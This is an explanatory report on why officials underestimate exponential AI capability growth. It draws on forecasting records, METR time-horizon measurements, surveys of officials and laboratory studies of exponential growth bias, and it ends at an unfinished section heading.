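# Why officials underweight fast AI capability growth, and what communication helps

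## Exponential growth, AI timelines and what it means to underweight them

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved faster in the 2020s than most officials and most forecasters expected. Officials (ministers, legislators, their staff and civil servants) still have to plan for it, and passing a statute or setting up a regulator takes years. Scholars of law, psychology and foreign policy have long studied why governments respond late to fast growth and to expert warnings, mostly in pandemics, climate change and war. Some blame people's mental arithmetic, some the credibility of whoever gives the warning, and some what politicians stand to lose by acting on it.

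### Linear and exponential growth

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in every period. It grows exponentially when it gains the same percentage in every period, so that the larger it is, the more it gains. Teichman and Zamir (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*, contrast an author who adds five pages a day to a manuscript (5, 10, 15, 20) with a culture of bacteria in which every cell keeps splitting in two (1, 2, 4, 8, 16). Anything that grows by a constant percentage doubles at regular intervals, and the length of that interval is its doubling time. If N0 is the starting amount, d the doubling time and t the time elapsed, then

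N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d)

The exponent t/d is simply the number of doublings that fit into the time.

Suppose that AI systems can handle tasks that take a skilled person two hours, that this length doubles every six months, and that a law takes three years from first draft to entry into force. These figures are illustrative. The length doubles six times in those three years, so when the law takes effect, AI can handle tasks of 2 × 2^6 = 128 hours, or a little over three working weeks. An official who sees the length grow from two hours to four in the first six months, and expects it to grow by two more hours every six months after that, would predict 14 hours.

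| Months from first draft | Doubling every six months | Adding two hours every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 | 8 | 6 |
| 18 | 16 | 8 |
| 24 | 32 | 10 |
| 30 | 64 | 12 |
| 36 | 128 | 14 |

At six months the two columns agree. At a year they differ by two hours, which measurement error could hide. By the time the law applies, the straight-line estimate is too low by a factor of nine. The last doubling adds 64 hours, more than the 62 hours gained over the previous two and a half years. Each doubling adds about as much as all the growth before it, which *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives as the reason exponential growth seems slow at first and then explosive.

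People learn very little from the word "exponential" unless they also know the doubling time. If the task length in the example doubled once a year, the law would apply to systems that handle 16-hour tasks, and the straight-line guess of 14 hours would have been nearly right. If it doubled every four months, those systems would handle 1,024-hour tasks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time for real software tasks at roughly seven months, which would turn two hours into about 71 over three years.

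Nothing doubles forever. A virus runs out of people to infect, and its curve bends into an S. Teichman and Zamir add that exponential growth can be hard to tell from linear or other growth in its early stages, and they think it would be overly cautious to treat every fast-growing phenomenon as a threat that needs a fierce response. So an official can expect less growth than the formula gives without making a mistake, if the reasons are good.

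### Timelines, forecasts and scenarios

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated capability, given as a single date or a probability distribution over dates. If capability grows exponentially, the time needed to reach a level N is d × log2(N/N0), where d is the doubling time and N0 is the starting level. Going from two-hour tasks to 160-hour tasks, roughly a month of work, takes 6.3 doublings, or a little over three years at six months per doubling. If task length instead grew by two hours every six months, it would take almost forty years. An official who extrapolates in a straight line therefore underestimates how capable AI will be when a law takes effect, and also places a capability that is one parliamentary term away a generation into the future.

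A forecaster might give a 50 percent chance that some capability arrives by 2030 and a 10 percent chance that it arrives by 2027. An official who writes down only the midpoint, 2030, loses the 10 percent chance of early arrival, which matters most to anyone whose job is to prepare for bad surprises.

Officials often receive forecasts and scenarios in the same document. A forecast is a claim about what is likely to happen, while a scenario describes what would happen if stated conditions held, without claiming that they will. Bengio and colleagues use both. They take four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD): AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each has a historical parallel. The parallel for stalling is the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. The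 parallel for acceleration is DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially for two decades. Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and attach no probabilities to them.

They also report a pilot study that asked how likely it is that AI will advance as much in two years, at some point in the next few years, as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20 percent. Superforecasters, who are generalists skilled at prediction, gave 8 percent. Assuming that AI systems come to outperform human researchers on month-long projects, forecasters' estimates rose to 18 percent. That last figure is a conditional forecast, meaning the probability of an outcome if a given scenario occurs.

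Events can count against a forecast, and over many forecasts one can measure how well a forecaster's probabilities match what happens. A scenario isn't wrong just because its conditions never came about. An official who reads the scenario "progress accelerates" as a prediction may feel misled if progress doesn't accelerate, and one who reads four scenarios as equally likely is giving each a 25 percent probability that nobody estimated.

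### Three steps at which a forecast loses force

To underweight a forecast is to give it less influence on a decision than its evidence warrants, so an official who sets aside a poorly supported forecast is not underweighting it. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy, in which officials who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society vulnerable. Reasonable people can favor either course.

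*Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) examines why foreign-policy makers accept some warnings while others are "ignored, disbelieved or simply not acted upon." A forecast of fast growth can lose influence in much the same way, at any of three steps. Suppose an official receives the two-hour example as a forecast. The official may *misjudge* the growth, hearing "doubles every six months" and picturing 14 hours. Or the official may correctly calculate 128 hours but *discount* the figure because the forecaster seems unreliable or the range of uncertainty seems too wide to be useful. Or the official may believe the figure and still *not act*, leaving the bill unchanged.

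An observer can't easily tell the three apart, because in each case the bill goes unamended. But a better chart helps only the official who misjudged, and it may irritate the one who understood but doubted the source. Some of the fault may also lie with the warnings rather than the listener. *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (Meyer, 2020) reports that research on cases from Rwanda in 1994 to Crimea in 2014 found that the literature had overestimated how many real warnings governments received and underestimated how hard it is to warn persuasively. Many of the warnings were vague or hedged.

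### Five candidate explanations

*Exponential growth bias* is the tendency to underestimate where exponential growth leads, often by treating it as linear. The economists Levy and Tasoff (2012) estimated that about a third of a representative US sample were fully biased, and they found that laboratory subjects were largely unaware of their error. The bias belongs to the misjudging step, but Teichman and Zamir point out that it can also affect policy through voters. An official who fully understands exponential growth may still not act because the voters they answer to misjudge it.

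*Motivated reasoning* is the tendency to reach the conclusions one wants to reach (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, 2025). It works mainly at the discounting step, where an official objects to flaws in an unwelcome forecast that they would accept in a welcome one, though it can also distort the estimate of growth. Meikle and Bonner's *Unaware and Unaccepting* (2024) tested for both motivated reasoning and exponential growth bias in two experiments on AI with several hundred Americans. The University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds* (2024) reports that they found both. Participants rejected the unpleasant implications of rapid progress even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves, which is hard to explain by bad arithmetic alone.

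*Reasonable distrust after failed predictions* also leads officials to discount warnings, and it need not be an error. Officials hear warnings from all sides, usually attached to a request for money, and Meyer notes that they learn to look for the interest behind the claim. They also remember false alarms. In 2020, many in Britain recalled that critics had accused the government of overreacting to the mild swine flu of 2009. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) traces the claim that exponential growth in computing will continue indefinitely and produce runaway change, in much the same form, from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge to AI executives such as Mustafa Suleyman. AI research has also gone through slumps, known as AI winters. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, warned that another plateau, even a temporary one, could lead officials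 to dismiss both the earlier warnings and the people who gave them. How much distrust is reasonable depends on the particular forecaster's record, so it is a mistake to distrust everyone in the field because of one forecaster's failures.

*Short electoral horizons* operate at the last step. A politician who takes a precaution spends money and annoys constituents now, while the benefit may come in someone else's term and may not be visible if the precaution works. One of the most successful conflict warnings in Meyer's research appealed to these electoral concerns. Besides the suffering abroad, it described how domestic groups such as evangelical Christians would react to the escalation and the electoral damage that might follow.

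The *Collingridge dilemma* is named after David Collingridge, who studied the social control of technology. In his 1980 formulation, quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), people know too little about a technology's harms to justify controlling it while they still can, and by the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow." The dilemma encourages officials to discount harms early, when the uncertainty is real, and to avoid acting later, when too much already depends on the technology. Lawyers use a related term, the "pacing problem," which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) explains as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. Exponential growth makes both problems worse by shortening the time between when it is too early to justify controls and when it is too late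 to impose them easily. In the worked example, half of all the growth occurs in the last six months before the law takes effect.

*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) names two ways to ease the dilemma: making rules agile enough to change as understanding improves, and trying early to predict the futures a technology might bring. The second still requires officials to decide whether to believe forecasts. Collingridge's own remedies rely less on prediction and include keeping several technical options open and favoring decisions that people can later correct.

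### Evidence that would tell them apart

A late response proves very little about its cause. Teichman and Zamir argue that exponential growth bias probably helped delay government action on COVID-19 and climate change, but they concede that nobody can make strong causal claims about its effect on policy. They also distinguish the bias from motivated reasoning and from myopia, the habit of giving the future too little weight relative to the present, because each may need a different remedy.

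Researchers can get better evidence by asking the same official three separate questions: how large the quantity will be, how probable that outcome is, and what the government should do. They can then vary one feature of the forecast or of the official's situation and see which answer changes.

| Explanation | Step | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth bias | Misjudging (among officials or their voters) | Projections fall near a straight line; working through the doublings raises them, and support for action rises too |
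| Motivated reasoning | Mainly discounting | With the growth data unchanged, people doubt the forecast more when its consequences are unwelcome |
| Reasonable distrust | Discounting | Belief rises when the forecaster has a good record or nothing to gain, whether or not the news is welcome |
| Short electoral horizons | Not acting | Officials believe the forecast, and those who face no election soon act on it more often |
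| Collingridge dilemma | Discounting early, not acting late | Officials accept cheap, reversible measures and refuse costly or permanent ones on the same forecast |

Distrust and motivated reasoning are the hardest pair of explanations to separate, because an official who cites past failed predictions may be weighing them honestly or looking for an excuse. Marco Islam and Christoph Drobner found a way to separate them in a field experiment during the pandemic, which National Affairs' *Thinking about issues* summarizes. They randomly varied how much people stood to gain from visiting a café. Participants with more to gain went more often and also rated the risk lower. They lowered their ratings before the visit, without having learned anything new, so the lower ratings look like self-justification rather than honest updating. Researchers can hardly assign officials a stake in AI policy at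 random, but they can show two groups of officials the same growth rate and vary whether it supports a conclusion the officials would like.

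## The record of AI forecasts, and what officials expected

Showing that people underestimated AI requires written forecasts with a number and a date. Professional forecasters and AI researchers have made many of these. There is much less evidence of what officials expected, and most of it concerns AI's effects rather than dates.

### Forecasts and outcomes

In 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, 169 superforecasters and subject specialists took part in a Forecasting Research Institute tournament with 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the forecasts on the first 38 questions to resolve. It also reports how much probability each group had given to the actual results on four AI benchmarks.

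| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters gave these outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and specialists gave them 24.6 percent. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress, though the four errors should perhaps count as closer to one, since the same advance in language models lay behind all of them. The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. For 2024, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at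 least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Someone who discounted every optimistic technology forecast in 2022 would have done well on hydrogen but badly on AI.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it did not beat the rule either.

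In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scores a more recent batch of forecasts, covering the 18 months to October 2026. He finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18.

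Todd was more bullish than most forecasters but still underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030. Models reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd predicted 23 percent by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast, but models had already scored 53 percent by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

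Todd has some stake in this verdict, having argued in March 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, had a significant chance of arriving by 2030. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss. But the list includes forecasts that now look too high, such as Todd's own median of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026.

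One reason Todd gives for the slow forecasts is an example of exponential growth bias. Todd had not fully appreciated that a benchmark score doubling from 2 to 4 percent is a step of the same size as one doubling from 10 to 20 percent, and had thought of it as more like a rise from 10 to 12. Even a specialist who writes about AI growth for a living was thinking linearly. The other reason was uncertainty rather than a mistake in arithmetic. AI progress had sped up after 2024, but nobody could tell in early 2025 whether the faster pace would last, so Todd often forecast a pace between the old and the new.

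The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, over 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. The Institute's expert panel expected faster progress, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

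Forecasters who knew about their earlier misses still struggled to keep up with AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Panelists predicted the longest software task that an AI model would complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median predictions were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On May 8, a new model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) similarly describes one forecaster whose January prediction for the same kind of measure looked clearly too low by early March.

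The panel's long-range answers are much more cautious. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert sees a 50 percent chance that it happens by 2050. Together, these answers imply a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 (80 percent times 50 percent), though an official could easily misread them as "experts expect AGI by 2050."

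### How METR measures time horizons

The software-task figures come from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR pays skilled engineers to attempt a set of tasks and records how long they take. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the set used until mid-2026, which had 228 tasks with about four human attempts each. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

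METR then has each AI model attempt the tasks several times and fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

Here t is the time a person needs and p is the model's chance of success. A more capable model has a higher α, while β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the 50 percent time horizon is t = 2^(α/β). For 80 percent success the left side is about 1.39, which gives a shorter horizon, 2^((α − 1.39)/β). GPT-4 had a 50 percent horizon of about 4 minutes. The curve does not use models' release dates, so the exponential trend METR found by plotting horizons against those dates is not built into the method.

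A time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work alone. Nor does a two-hour horizon mean that a model completes every two-hour task half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also says its human times resemble those of a new hire or a freelancer, since an employee who already knows the project would be faster.

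METR's first time-horizon chart, published in March 2025, showed a long-run doubling time of about seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the analysis with more tasks and found a similar 196 days. Recent models have improved faster. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026), horizons were growing about tenfold a year by February 2026 (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with threefold a year before 2024 (doubling every 7.6 months). The same post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a sizable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

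The slowdown had not happened by November. By then the tasks had become a problem, since METR considered any reading above 16 hours unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new evidence on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, with a doubling time still near 3.6 months.

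METR also added tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Whether to extrapolate

The doubling time is more reliable than any individual horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human timings, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. A systematic error in the timings could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be affected if METR recruited stronger engineers for the harder tasks, which has not been tested.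 METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also acknowledges that METR's results became more sensitive to analysts' choices as models neared the top of its task range. Correcting one mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, equivalent to about five weeks of growth at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

Nguyen and Fithian question whether every doubling in task length reflects the same improvement in AI. They find that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly all equally difficult for AI. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 with little improvement, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes much more, though both are tenfold gains. This means that the early part of the chart exaggerates progress relative to the later part, though they do not dispute the exponential growth. Their result leaves open how difficulty rises among tasks that take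 weeks.

The most direct challenge comes from data on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal AI use. At 80 percent success, the projections are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If real work trailed the benchmark by a constant factor, a forecast based on the chart would come true about 18 months late at the current pace, or three years late at the older one. A delay of that length would matter more to a company than to a legislature. But Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections did. If so, the horizon for real work has a longer doubling time, and the forecasts will be later every year.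 Four months of data from one company isn't enough to tell, but an official who receives a time-horizon forecast should ask whether the gap to real work is constant or growing.

### What officials expected

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed random samples of elected county, municipal and township officials, 524 in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). The researchers knew of only one earlier study of US policymakers' opinions on AI, which dealt with uses such as self-driving vehicles and robotic surgery.

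Asked about the period from 2025 to 2050, 83 percent of these officials expected AI to increase surveillance and 69 percent expected more misinformation. Forty-eight percent thought it would reduce the number of local jobs, while 17 percent thought it would increase it. On the national economy, 38 percent expected growth, 24 percent expected a decline, and 22 percent said they didn't know. Just over half did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 57 percent thought it unlikely that their local government would have to make any in the next few years.

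None of this shows whether the officials underestimated how fast AI would improve. Someone who expects fewer jobs by 2050 may expect the losses in 2027 or in 2049, and the survey had no question about when AI would gain any particular ability. The question about upcoming decisions comes closest to a timeline, but the answers may reflect what township boards normally decide as much as any view of technology. The survey also covered local officials, who don't write national AI law, and its second wave took place in 2023. So it is fair to say officials have been slow to act on AI, but claims about what they believed are mostly inferred from what they did.

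Between the 2022 and 2023 survey waves, officials' support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 percent, and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans. In 2022, officials were evenly split on whether AI's effects up to 2100 would be good or bad overall. In 2023, 55 percent expected bad effects and 22 percent good ones. ChatGPT came out between the two waves. Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other influences, but the timing suggests that a product officials could try for themselves affected their views within months.

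### Reasons to discount

"AI as Normal Technology," a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known case against using capability forecasts to guide policy. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, getting people to use them and reorganizing work around them. They argue that most of the effects on society come in the last two stages, whose pace depends on training, liability law, procurement and habit. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings laid out around steam engines. An official who holds this view can accept METR's chart in full and still expect the economy to change slowly.

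Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, write that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They also say that readers who adopted their view because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it. The thesis does not depend on how good the latest model is, so a run of impressive models does not refute it.

Much of the economic record supports them. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025, which is more than the 4 percent most forecasters expected but still a small share. As of October 2026, AI had not had large effects on GDP or employment, as Todd and most other forecasters had predicted. People who expected benchmark scores to rise years later than they did were about right on these two figures, which finance ministries watch most closely.

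But adoption has been fast in some fields. By mid-2026, customers were paying the two leading AI companies over $100 billion a year, sooner than superforecasters expected. In mathematics, Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that the share of preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August, and 6 percent credited AI with a substantial research contribution. A mathematician needs no license, new building or procurement contract to use a model, and a correct proof is useful as soon as it exists. How long adoption takes therefore depends on the field. Slow adoption can reassure officials who plan unemployment insurance, but not those who guard against cyberattacks, because a handful of early adopters is enough to cause harm.

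Past AI forecasts give officials another reason for doubt. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists overoptimistic predictions by prominent researchers. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do." The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that exponential growth in computing would lead to humanlike abilities by about 2010. Computing power kept growing exponentially, but Moravec was wrong about what it would produce, and one can likewise doubt forecasts of what growth in time horizons will produce.

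An archive of failures can't show how often such predictions fail, because it leaves out the successes. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts both, and found that only one of five settled forecasts had come true. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would soon write 90 percent of code. This record looks much worse for company leaders than Todd's verdict, but the ledger collects the most prominent claims and marks a forecast as missed once its deadline passes, whereas Todd treats one that comes true a year late as a near miss. A minister whose bill will take three years to pass can tolerate a forecast that is a year late, but one that is 29 years late, like Simon and Newell's, is useless. The minister may not be able to tell in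 advance which kind a forecast will be.

### What an official could have believed in 2023

In mid-2023, almost two years before METR published its chart, an official had no clear reason from the available record to think that forecasters underestimated AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) reviewed 69 resolved forecasts on the prediction platform Metaculus, and cited an earlier analysis of 64 AI questions that had found weak, inconclusive evidence of a bias towards faster progress.

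Teaching officials about exponential growth would have removed only part of the error in their forecasts. Suppose an official in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, had known its 4-minute horizon and the seven-month doubling time. The official would have expected a horizon of 4 hours and 16 minutes by September 2026, six doublings later. A colleague who added 4 minutes every seven months would have expected 28 minutes. If the best models can now handle a working week, about 40 hours, then linear thinking accounts for a ninefold error and the acceleration in AI progress for roughly another ninefold. The 40 hours is a rough figure from a different set of tasks, so neither factor is precise.

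Forecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed widely about human-level AI. Superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, and specialists gave 9 percent, though only five of them answered. For 2050 the figures were about 20 and 46 percent. An official who read these forecasts could reasonably have concluded that AGI was unlikely within the decade and declined to reorganize the welfare state around it, but ignoring it altogether would have been harder to defend. Governments restrict building on land that floods once a century, which has about a 7 percent chance of flooding in any seven years.

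## Laboratory experiments on judging exponential growth

The official who added 4 minutes every seven months and expected a 28-minute horizon is a made-up example. Since 1975, psychologists and economists have measured how many real people reason this way, how far off their estimates are, and whether anything improves them. The participants were mostly students and members of the public, who answered questions about pollution, ponds and savings accounts.

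### The pollution experiment

In 1975 William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed participants an air pollution index for 1970 to 1974, either as numbers (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) or as a graph. Some had to predict by intuition what the index would be in 1979 if nobody acted to stop the growth, and others had to say when it would reach 25,000. Teichman and Zamir give the correct answers as 25,000 and 1979. In some versions of the task, 90 percent of participants gave less than half the correct value, and two thirds gave less than a tenth of it, which means an index below 2,500. Adding the latest yearly increase, 93, five more times would have given 613.

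Participants did no better when they had to write down an estimate for each of the five years instead of only for 1979. The graph didn't help either.

Wagenaar and Han Timmers then tried the problem without numbers. They showed participants a computer screen on which small squares representing duckweed spread exponentially over a 10-by-10-centimeter square representing a pond. Participants overestimated how long the duckweed would take to cover the pond. Teichman and Zamir point out that anyone who underestimates growth in a closed space will also overestimate the time left before it fills up. They compare this to a well-known puzzle about lily pads that double every day and cover a lake in 48 days. Many people say day 24 when asked when the lake was half covered, but the answer is day 47, so an official who planned to step in at the halfway point would have one day left to act.

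Seeing more data points made people's estimates of exponential growth worse. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students in Leiden series that covered the same rise with three, five or seven points. For example, one rise appeared as 3, 20, 148 or as 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148. Students had 20 seconds for each problem. Those who saw three points gave answers about three times as high as those who saw seven.

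Wagenaar and Timmers split the students' answers into a part that depended on how fast the series grew and a part that did not. Sparser charts changed only the second part. The students became more willing to name a large number but remained almost completely insensitive to the growth rate. So an official who sees a three-point chart may well give a higher estimate without understanding the doubling time any better, and could overestimate a quantity that grows slowly.

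### Hamann's critique

For almost fifty years, researchers have treated the 1975 experiment as the founding demonstration of exponential growth bias. In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) calls the experiment seriously flawed and notes that researchers cite it more and more.

One flaw is that the pollution series is not quite exponential, because it grows by a different multiple each year: 2.33, 2.86, 2.75 and 2.69. Wagenaar and Sagaria started from the powers of e (about 2.718) and rounded them to whole numbers. The rounding matters once a participant extends the series. Multiplying 148 five times by the last multiplier gives about 20,900 for 1979, but using the first gives about 10,200, which would count as less than half the correct answer. The correct answer is also unclear, because the tenth power of e is 22,026, not 25,000. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential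 growth*, a 1977 article by Timmers and Wagenaar, gives 22,026 for the same series.

Hamann also objects to the use of air pollution as the subject. Pollution doesn't have to grow exponentially, and the five numbers fit more than one curve, so participants could reasonably make different assumptions about its future. A polynomial of the fourth degree passes exactly through all five numbers and reaches only 4,353 in 1979, so a participant who used it would count as someone who badly underestimates growth. Others may have thought that pollution would level off as the air became unbearable or factories ran out of fuel.

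A low answer in the 1975 experiment could therefore mean that the participant misjudged the growth, or saw it clearly and doubted it would last. The experiment can't separate the two, just as an observer can't tell which of them explains why an official left a bill unamended. The choice of curve can't fully explain the low answers, because two thirds of participants answered below 2,500 and the polynomial gives a much higher number. Those participants could have answered so low because they expected pollution to level off.

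Hamann also takes the episode as a reminder that experienced, well-meaning researchers can themselves underestimate exponential growth, and that those who cite a study can repeat its errors for decades.

Teichman and Zamir reply that the criticism does not undermine the many later studies of the bias. They are right about studies that state the growth rate. A question that gives an asset's starting value and its percentage growth per period has one correct answer, and doubts about air pollution don't affect that answer. The reply is weaker for the 1978 study of data points, which reused the pollution series. We can still learn from that study's comparison between groups of students, but not from the size of their errors.

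### Two formulas for the bias

Economists have described the bias with formulas that say how much growth a biased person perceives. If a quantity grows at a rate i for t periods, it ends up (1 + i)^t times as large. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, extended Wagenaar and Sagaria's idea that people shrink the exponent. In a simple version of their model, a person perceives

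(1 + i)^((1 − θ)t)

where θ runs from 0 (no bias) to 1 (no growth perceived at all). When a quantity doubles every period, i equals 1. After six doublings it is 2^6 = 64 times as large, but a person with θ = 0.5 perceives 2^3 = 8, as if it had doubled only three times.

Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, mix compound and simple growth instead:

∏(1 + αi) + Σ(1 − α)i

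α measures accuracy. The first term compounds a fraction α of each period's growth rate, and the second adds the rest without compounding. With α = 0, six doublings give 1 + 6 = 7. With α = 0.5, the compound part is 1.5^6, or about 11.4, and the simple part is 6 × 0.5 = 3, for a total of about 14.4.

The table applies both formulas to the earlier example of two-hour tasks whose length doubles six times before a law takes effect.

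| Perception of six doublings | Growth factor | Two-hour tasks become |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 64 | 128 hours |
| Shrunken exponent, θ = 0.5 | 8 | 16 hours |
| Mixed growth, α = 0 | 7 | 14 hours |
| Mixed growth, α = 0.5 | 14.4 | 28.8 hours |
| Mixed growth, α = 0.6 | 19.2 | 38.4 hours |

The official who predicted 14 hours has an α of zero (full bias), as did a third of Levy and Tasoff's US sample. The median α was 0.6, and a person with that α would expect less than a third of the correct figure. Ninety-six percent of the sample had an α below 1. Participants answered online, were paid for accuracy and could use a calculator or ask a friend.

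The two formulas differ most at the start. With θ = 0.5, a person perceives one doubling as a factor of 1.4 instead of 2. Levy and Tasoff's formula predicts no error after one period, because nothing has compounded yet, and three quarters of their sample got one-period questions exactly right. This matters for briefings because an official who correctly answers "four hours" when asked about the next six months may still misjudge the figure for the date the law takes effect by a factor of nine.

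Levy and Tasoff's formula also implies that the error is larger when the briefer states growth over a shorter period, because shorter periods leave more compounding to neglect. The same growth can be described as "quadruples every year," "doubles every six months" or "grows 12.2 percent a month." Over three years, a person with α = 0 would expect two-hour tasks to grow to 20 hours on hearing the first phrase, 14 on hearing the second and about 11 on hearing the third.

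No single formula fits everyone. In the survey, about 15 percent of participants gave estimates below linear growth or above the correct exponential figure. Fabian Christandl and Detlef Fetchenhauer asked people to describe their thoughts while they estimated growth. About a third only multiplied the rate by the number of periods. Others also added something for compounding, usually too little, and some guessed. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, use the term "as-if models" for formulas that merely predict what people believe or do. Levy and Tasoff likewise caution against taking their picture of two separate accounts literally.

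The bias also shows up outside the laboratory. Stango and Zinman found that more-biased households borrow more and save less. In Levy and Tasoff's sample, people with fully accurate perceptions had 55 to 90 percent more savings than fully biased people of similar income, education and age. These are correlations, but they suggest that the bias measured in experiments carries over into real decisions. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast found the same bias with real infection counts in March 2020.

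### What fails to remove the bias, and what helps

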